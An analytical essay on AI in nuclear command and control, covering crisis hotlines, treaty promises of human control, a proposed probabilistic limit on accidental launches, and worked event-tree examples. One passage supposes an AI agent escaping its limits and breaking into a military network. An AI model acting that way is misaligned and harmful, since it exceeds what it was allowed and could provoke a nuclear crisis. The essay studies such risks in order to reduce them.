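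Machine translation would save time but needs care. The Russian word *bezopasnost*, for example, means both "safety" and "security". A message about measures for the *bezopasnost* of missiles could be about preventing an accident or protecting the missiles from attack, and the second might sound like preparation for war. On the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which dates from 1963, each government writes in its own language and the receiver translates. A machine could produce a first draft within seconds and mark words with more than one meaning, while a human translator worked from the original. The sender should never send only the machine's version.

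### Reaching the other side in a crisis

Harvey, a former senior Pentagon official for nuclear matters, argues in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (2019) that America's leaders need much better ways to confer during a nuclear crisis, including with allies and potentially with adversaries. He compares the usual presidential conference, which centers on choosing an attack option, to a multiple-choice test. A call to the suspected attacker might be the quickest way to learn that a launch was an accident.

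The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, has proposed a system called CATALINK for this purpose. Leaders of the nuclear-armed states would have simple devices for sending each other short, encrypted messages. The messages would pass from relay to relay over many kinds of radio link, so they could get through when the internet and telephones had failed. The design would be open for every member to inspect, because no government would trust a sealed device built by a rival.

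CATALINK has little need for AI, and its designers have good reason to keep the devices simple. It could prove which government had sent a message but not that the message was honest. It is still a proposal, and a leader might not use it even if it were built. When the United States shot down the Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and China declined.

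In September 2026 the United States announced a new channel with China for AI incidents, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. Axios reported that the two governments had also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". They were due to hold their next exchange by November. The announcement concerned AI incidents in general, and it is unclear whether the channel would cover missile warnings or nuclear command.

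A prompt message between governments could reduce nuclear risk if an AI agent escaped its limits and broke into a military network. The victim might take the break-in for the start of an attack by the agent's home country. A message from that country could offer another explanation and include technical details, such as the addresses the agent had used and when it began, so that the victim could check part of the story against its own records. Without those details, the message would be only a denial, which a real attacker would also send.

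### Better tracking can frighten the other side

Software that tracks mobile missile launchers can give early warning of an attack, but it can also help planners target those launchers. Shanahan considered continuous tracking of nuclear forces especially destabilising and objected to it.

By the Soviet planning figure, 15% of mobile launchers would survive and could destroy 80 targets. If a rival cut their survival to 5%, the remaining launchers could destroy only about 27. That may still be a terrible retaliation, but the leader who owns the launchers might no longer be sure of it, and Yarynich argues that this certainty is what allows him to wait.

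Finding a launcher once is much easier than destroying it. A launcher that drives off at 40 kilometres an hour during a missile's 30-minute flight could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If one warhead destroys a launcher within 5 kilometres, it covers about 79 square kilometres, so an attacker would need about 16 warheads per launcher. Roads would reduce that number, and clouds, decoys and tunnels would increase it. Horowitz and colleagues warn more generally that a disarming strike needs information in real time.

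Continuous tracking would remove much of this protection if missiles could also receive new targets in flight. Ryabikhin writes that a newer Russian command system can do this for several modern missiles, though he does not say how much their aim can change.

Submarines matter even more, because almost every argument for waiting depends on them. Horowitz and colleagues expect that machine learning might help find them and that uncrewed vessels might follow them. Submarines at sea are far harder to find than trucks in a forest, and no public evidence shows that AI has changed this. But submarines serve for decades, so a government planning them may react to what it fears a rival could do by 2040.

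A government that expected to lose its submarines and mobile missiles because of better U.S. tracking might launch earlier, delegate launch authority, or build the automatic system that Belyakov wanted in 1985. The United States would then face a rival more likely to fire by mistake. U.S. planners should weigh that risk against the benefit of earlier warning. An agreement not to track each other's submarines would be difficult to verify, because navies use the same sonar data and software to defend their own ships.

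## Human control or a measured limit on accidents

Governments have made very few promises about AI in NC3, and most of these are to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose a different kind of rule, under which each country would keep the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear launch below an agreed number, such as 1 in 10 million, and could choose how to do so. A system that keeps people in control can still be dangerous, but nobody may be able to tell whether a system meets the limit on accidents.

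### What governments have promised

In a 2022 paper for a review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, France, Britain and the United States said they would "maintain human control and involvement" in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan notes that they did not mention AI. The State Department put similar language in a draft of its declaration on military AI, but the published version does not refer to nuclear weapons.

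Presidents Biden and Xi promised less when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which leaves out the warning and advice that come before a decision. The statement was still a step forward for China, because Saltini had found in 2023 that Chinese officials had not made clear whether people would stay in the loop for critical nuclear decisions.

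The U.S. Congress, in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, made it American policy that AI should not compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards". (The NDAA, or National Defense Authorization Act, is the yearly law that sets military policy.) Congress named how the weapons function, how messages from commanders are validated, and the need for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. It also wrote that careful use of AI could make early-warning networks more secure. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, presents it as ensuring human control in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*. That description seems too strong, because Congress did not require any test or report.

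The broadest text came a year later, on 1 December 2025, when the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of NC3 systems as a whole and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" this. Every nuclear-armed state voted against the resolution or abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026).

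Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted against the resolution on nuclear command. It also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which its delegation feared could lead to "a global governance regime". The broader resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. Many governments were therefore willing to discuss military AI but not to make demands about nuclear command. The Assembly put the nuclear question on its provisional agenda for 2026.

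| Text | What people must control | Force |
|---|---|---|
| French, British and American statement, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing a decision | A statement of policy that does not mention AI |
| Biden-Xi affirmation, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Not binding |
| Section 1638, defence act for 2025 | Carrying out a president's decision | American policy, with no test or reporting duty |
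| UN resolution, 2025 | NC3 systems as a whole | Not binding, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it |

Suppose a country installs a program that merges all its sensor data and shows the president a single verdict, without the evidence behind it. The president still decides, and officers still turn the keys. This arrangement would satisfy the Biden-Xi affirmation and probably Section 1638. It would break the 2022 promise if the program's work counted as "critical", a word the three governments left undefined.

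### The defence bills of 2026

The newer American defence laws deal mainly with military AI in general. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for 2026, and none of those they analyse is specifically about NC3. The most relevant is Section 1533, which gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to write a standard framework for assessing AI models and until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. A system counts as "major" only if it has at least 500 users a year, and one used only by warning crews and a few senior staff might have fewer. Basumallik and colleagues make the same point about powerful systems in general, and suggest that Congress ask how the Pentagon will assess those outside the definition.

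The act also required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI. The committee's report to Congress is due by the end of January 2027 and must cover guardrails for human decision-making. At the end of June 2026 there was no public sign that the Pentagon had set up the committee.

Defense Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 put far more weight on speed. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He was setting policy for the whole department, so he may not have meant it for nuclear command. It would be a poor rule there because software cannot speed up the radar report.

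O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the 2027 defense authorization bill to keep people in authority over lethal force. PRIA's outline of the Senate bill, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, lists a ban on "using AI to decide a nuclear launch". Such a ban would be stronger than Section 1638, but it would cover the same narrow part of the process as the Biden-Xi affirmation. Congress had not settled the final text by late November 2026, but lawmakers hoped to pass the bill by the end of the year, according to Kasanmascheff in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

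### What a person's approval is worth

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She was speaking about conventional targeting, where the person who approves a strike may lack the time or information to challenge the software (Military Times, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). An officer with a few minutes to judge a missile warning could be in the same position.

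Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the hearing that policymakers should consider more than a system's degree of autonomy. He wanted them to ask whether the system relies on statistical inference, how it fails where it will be used, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. For NC3, the audits would have to happen during exercises, because an audit after a mistaken launch would be too late.

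Saltini and Pan argue that promises of human control create "a false sense of security". An error can pass through several people who all believe it. They add that governments have no simple way to check whether others are keeping such promises.

Arms inspectors usually have something physical to measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. Software has no comparable signature, and methods for examining the inside of a neural network are not mature enough to settle a dispute. Even if they were, the owner could install a different version after the inspectors left.

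The promises still have some value because they rule out a machine that launches by itself, which is the most dangerous use of AI in the chain. A country can also enforce that ban on itself with hardware. If a launch circuit needs two people to turn keys, no software elsewhere in the system can turn them.

### A limit borrowed from reactor safety

Saltini and Pan take their alternative from civil nuclear power. American regulators at first required backup safety features for reactors without calculating how likely each type of accident was. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study mapped the chains of failures that could release radiation and estimated the chance of each, a method called probabilistic risk assessment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission used the method more after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. By 1986 it had set a benchmark that a large release should happen less than once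 in a million years of reactor operation.

A rule like this sets the result and leaves the method open. In the commission's skydiving example, the regulator requires the parachute to open above 5,000 feet, and the skydiver may use either a ripcord or an automatic device. Saltini and Pan want nuclear-armed states to agree first that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use, and then to set measurable limits, such as fewer than one accidental launch every 10 million years. The same limit would apply whether a system used floppy disks or the newest AI, so governments would not have to rewrite it whenever the technology changed.

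If an accidental war killed a billion people, a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million would amount to an average of 100 deaths a year. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states exactly met that limit, the chance of at least one accidental launch in a century would be about 1 in 11,000.

The limit would need a careful definition of "accidental". The definition has to include a launch that a president deliberately orders because he believes a false warning, since this is one of the main dangers.

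The limit on accidents would also need to be paired with a limit on missed attacks and blocked orders, which Saltini and Pan do not propose. Engineers can usually make a reactor safer by shutting it down, but a nuclear force that never obeyed an order would meet the accident limit and be useless as a deterrent. The second limit would stop a country from meeting the first one in this way.

### Following one false report

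An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows it through each safeguard. In Saltini and Pan's example, an AI system hallucinates a threat, reporting one that isn't there. Other systems may correct the report automatically, or operators may catch the error by checking the original data. If both fail, staff may draw up a recommendation to strike. Saltini and Pan give no figures for these steps, so those below are invented.

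Suppose that there is one false threat report a year. Automatic checks miss 1 such report in 1,000. Operators miss 1 in 100 of the reports that reach them, and the leader orders a launch in 1 in 100 of the cases that the operators pass on. The yearly chance of a mistaken launch is

1 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001,

or 1 in 10 million. Now suppose that people come to trust the machine so much that operators miss half of the false reports they see, and the leader launches in 1 case in 10. The chance becomes

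1 × 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.00005,

or 1 in 20,000, which is 500 times higher.

| Over 10 million years | Careful people | People who trust the machine |
|---|---|---|
| False threat reports | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Automatic checks miss | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Operators also miss | 100 | 5,000 |
| Leader launches | 1 | 500 |

The machine is equally accurate in both columns, and a person approves every launch. To get back to the limit by improving the machine alone, engineers would have to make the automatic checks miss 500 times fewer false reports, or only 1 in 500,000.

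In the tree, taking away the leader's decision would multiply the risk by 100 if the people involved were careful, but by only 10 if they trusted the machine, because the leader would then be stopping fewer mistakes. A rule that requires human approval is therefore much more effective if it also specifies what the person must be able to see and check.

The assumed change in trust may be too large. In the cockpit experiment by Skitka and colleagues, students with an automated aid missed about 14 times as many events as students without one, while the tree uses a fiftyfold increase for operators. People can also trust a machine too little. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a tabletop exercise in which players had more confidence in human advisers than in AI tools. Sceptical officers would stop more false reports but might also dismiss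 a true one.

In exercises that Saltini describes, trust depended on what people already believed. Leaders who leaned towards aggression were readier to accept aggressive advice from AI. This matters because a yearly average can hide a few very dangerous days. Suppose that a country spends 1% of its time in a severe crisis, during which operators miss 1 false report in 10 and the leader launches in 1 case in 5. Those three or four days a year would add

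0.01 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0000002,

which is twice the limit for the whole year.

### Thirty million years of testing

The most direct way to test a limit would be to run the system and count the accidents. By the rule that applied to Northrop's missile filter, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10 million a year would take

3 / 0.0000001 = 30,000,000

system-years without an accident. The nuclear-armed states have kept their weapons for roughly 500 years in total, counting each country separately, without an accidental launch. By the same rule, this shows only that the rate is below about 1 in 170 a year, and even that assumes that every country's system has been equally safe and has never changed.

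Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, examined this problem for aircraft software in 1993. The usual target was a chance of failure below one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. They calculated that at this rate a single copy of the software would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies side by side would still take 114 years. They also concluded that neither statistical models that predict future failures from the faults found so far nor the use of several separately written programs could establish such a low rate.

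Testing each step of an event tree takes fewer trials than testing the whole system, because each step has a much higher failure rate. About 3,000 trials without a failure can support a rate of 1 in 1,000, and about 300 can support a rate of 1 in 100. Testing one step to the first rate and two to the second would take about 3,600 trials. But multiplying the results is valid only if operators are no more likely than usual to miss the reports that got past the automatic checks, and those reports are probably the most convincing ones.

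Testers could deal with this by passing each stage's failures to the next stage. They would run the automatic checks on 30 million simulated false reports, which takes only computer time, and about 30,000 would get through. Crews would judge these, mixed with simulated attacks so that they could not assume every report was false. The 300 or so that the crews failed to identify as false would go to people playing the leader. If none of them ordered a launch, the test would support the limit for reports of this kind. At ten minutes per report, judging the false reports would take the crews about 5,000 hours, which is expensive but possible.

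Such a test would measure safety only against the false reports its designers had thought to simulate. The rising moon in 1960, the test data on NORAD's live screens in 1979 and the sunlight that triggered Oko's false alarm in 1983 all surprised the systems' operators, so a test designed beforehand might well have left out all three.

Reactor engineers have another advantage, because pumps and valves fail often enough to leave useful records. They also know that these failures are not attempts to deceive them. An enemy who wanted to cause a false warning would look for the weakest branch of the tree, and such attacks do not occur at a steady yearly rate.

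### Faults that pass through every check

The simple multiplication also leaves out common-cause failures. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the reports that get past the automatic checks has a cause that deceives everyone else too, such as a merged display that has silently dropped the second sensor. These reports alone would produce a mistaken launch with a yearly chance of

1 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

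or 1 in 100,000. That is 100 times the limit. Better training for operators would not reduce it, because they would have no sign that anything was wrong.

Engineers often protect against software faults by running several programs and taking a majority vote. Three copies of the same program are little help, since they all contain the same mistake. Programs written by separate teams should fail together less often, but Knight and Leveson's experiment shows how badly a calculation that assumes independent failures can overstate the benefit. Most of their 27 programs were very reliable, and six passed all million tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed on about 125 of the million inputs. This happened on about 1,250, and in a few cases as many as eight programs failed at once.

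Multiplying the programs' separate failure rates would therefore have underestimated their joint failures by a factor of ten, even though the programmers had not shared their work. Teams that build different parts of a warning system may have much more in common than those programmers did. An analyst can account for something the teams share by adding a branch to the tree, but has to know about it first.

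### Using the numbers to compare designs

Saltini and Pan acknowledge that risk assessment deals poorly with people, organisations and safety culture. This is a serious limitation for NC3, where operators and leaders provide two of the three safeguards in the invented tree. They write that reactor regulators have kept defence in depth because of this limitation, using layers of safeguards that are very unlikely to fail at the same time. Regulators have also kept some fixed requirements, because they cannot always define a measurable result to aim for.

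Saltini and Pan also accept that countries might find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence, or decide that even 1 in 10 million was too high. They think the effort would still be worthwhile because it would show that promises of human control were inadequate. This assumes that officials would admit that the effort had failed. An office under pressure to approve a new system could instead change the estimated probability of an uncertain step from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 and report that the system met the limit. Outsiders could not check this because the inputs would be secret, so Saltini and Pan's objection that nobody can verify promises of human control also applies to their own proposal.

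The Reactor Safety Study had a similar problem. A review panel concluded in 1978 that it had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary. But the study was more useful for showing how accidents could happen than for estimating their frequency. It had identified small leaks combined with operators' mistakes as an important path to an accident, and in March 1979 much the same combination damaged the reactor at Three Mile Island.

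This suggests using event trees mainly to compare one design with another. Suppose a new program halves the number of false reports that reach operators but makes them five times as likely to accept each one. The risk changes by a factor of

0.5 × 5 = 2.5,

so the new program makes a mistaken launch two and a half times as likely. The designers do not need to know how often false reports occur or how often a leader would launch, as long as the new program leaves both unchanged. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in operators' errors from 1 in 100 to 5 in 100, they would need about 280 trials with each design. They should include the old program with a better screen as a third option, and count missed attacks as well as false alarms.

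Saltini and Pan's broader goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use, is itself a comparison with the old system. It would make a better rule than their number because testers could find evidence for or against it in months. But a system can be no worse than the old one and still be far too dangerous. Small increases can also compound. If each of five upgrades raises the risk by 20%, which is too little for most tests to detect, the final system is about two and a half times as dangerous as the original. Testers should therefore compare every new version with a fixed starting point as well as with the version before it.

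The Federation of American Scientists' memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* describes some of the necessary tests. It proposes that the Pentagon and the agency responsible for nuclear warheads write the framework together, and recommends measuring how often a model generates false information when given data like those it would process in service. Testers would also stage attacks on the system and watch its operators work while tired, distracted or under pressure. Watching the operators may be the most valuable test, since the 500-fold increase in the hypothetical example came entirely from people's trust.

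The memo sets no numerical limit, and it would leave the assessments to the Pentagon's chief AI office and STRATCOM. STRATCOM would also use the software, and it has told Congress that it wants AI to speed up decisions. Reactor operators must satisfy a separate commission that can refuse them a licence. An office with similar powers and access to secret test results would be better placed to reject a system that STRATCOM wanted.

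### Leaving some AI out

Governments could also exclude the hardest-to-test software from NC3. In 2023 Saltini urged the nuclear-weapon states to agree quickly on a moratorium on high-risk AI models. She proposed a scoring system to identify them, based on both the technology and its use. An opaque model that chose a path for messages would be less worrying than one that advised a leader on strategy. Avin and Amadae would go further and exclude all machine learning from NC3 on security grounds.

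Wehsener and colleagues include promises to renounce or limit AI in certain military systems among their confidence-building measures, which reduce mistrust between rivals without a full treaty. They saw considerable obstacles to a treaty, including that nobody knew whether it should restrict particular technologies or particular uses.

By 2024 Saltini was less enthusiastic about excluding certain advanced systems. She and Pan wrote that a ban might look decisive but would not guarantee a low risk of accidents, and that fixed rules could not keep up with new kinds of failure. This is a good argument against relying on a ban alone. But a ban can be sensible even without a calculation of the total risk, if it removes a danger with little loss.

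The case for keeping learned models out is clearest for authenticating launch orders, because exact methods already do that job better than a learned model could. Congress has in effect recognised this by naming the validation of messages in Section 1638. There is also a strong case for keeping language models out of deciding whether an attack is real, because testers have no real attacks to check the models' answers against. The case is much weaker for excluding a filter that sorts false tracks from ordinary launches, because engineers have plenty of records for testing it and the older methods make mistakes too.

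A country could check its own compliance with such a ban by inspecting the software before installing it. Convincing a rival of its compliance would be harder, because any promise about software is hard to verify.

A ban inside NC3 also wouldn't keep out the effects of AI used elsewhere, which are Shanahan's main worry. He recommends that American leaders require disclosure of any generative AI used in assessments that support nuclear options. Staff could start disclosing it now, without a treaty or new equipment. Disclosure would let the president's advisers see when two assessments that seemed to confirm each other had come from the same model.
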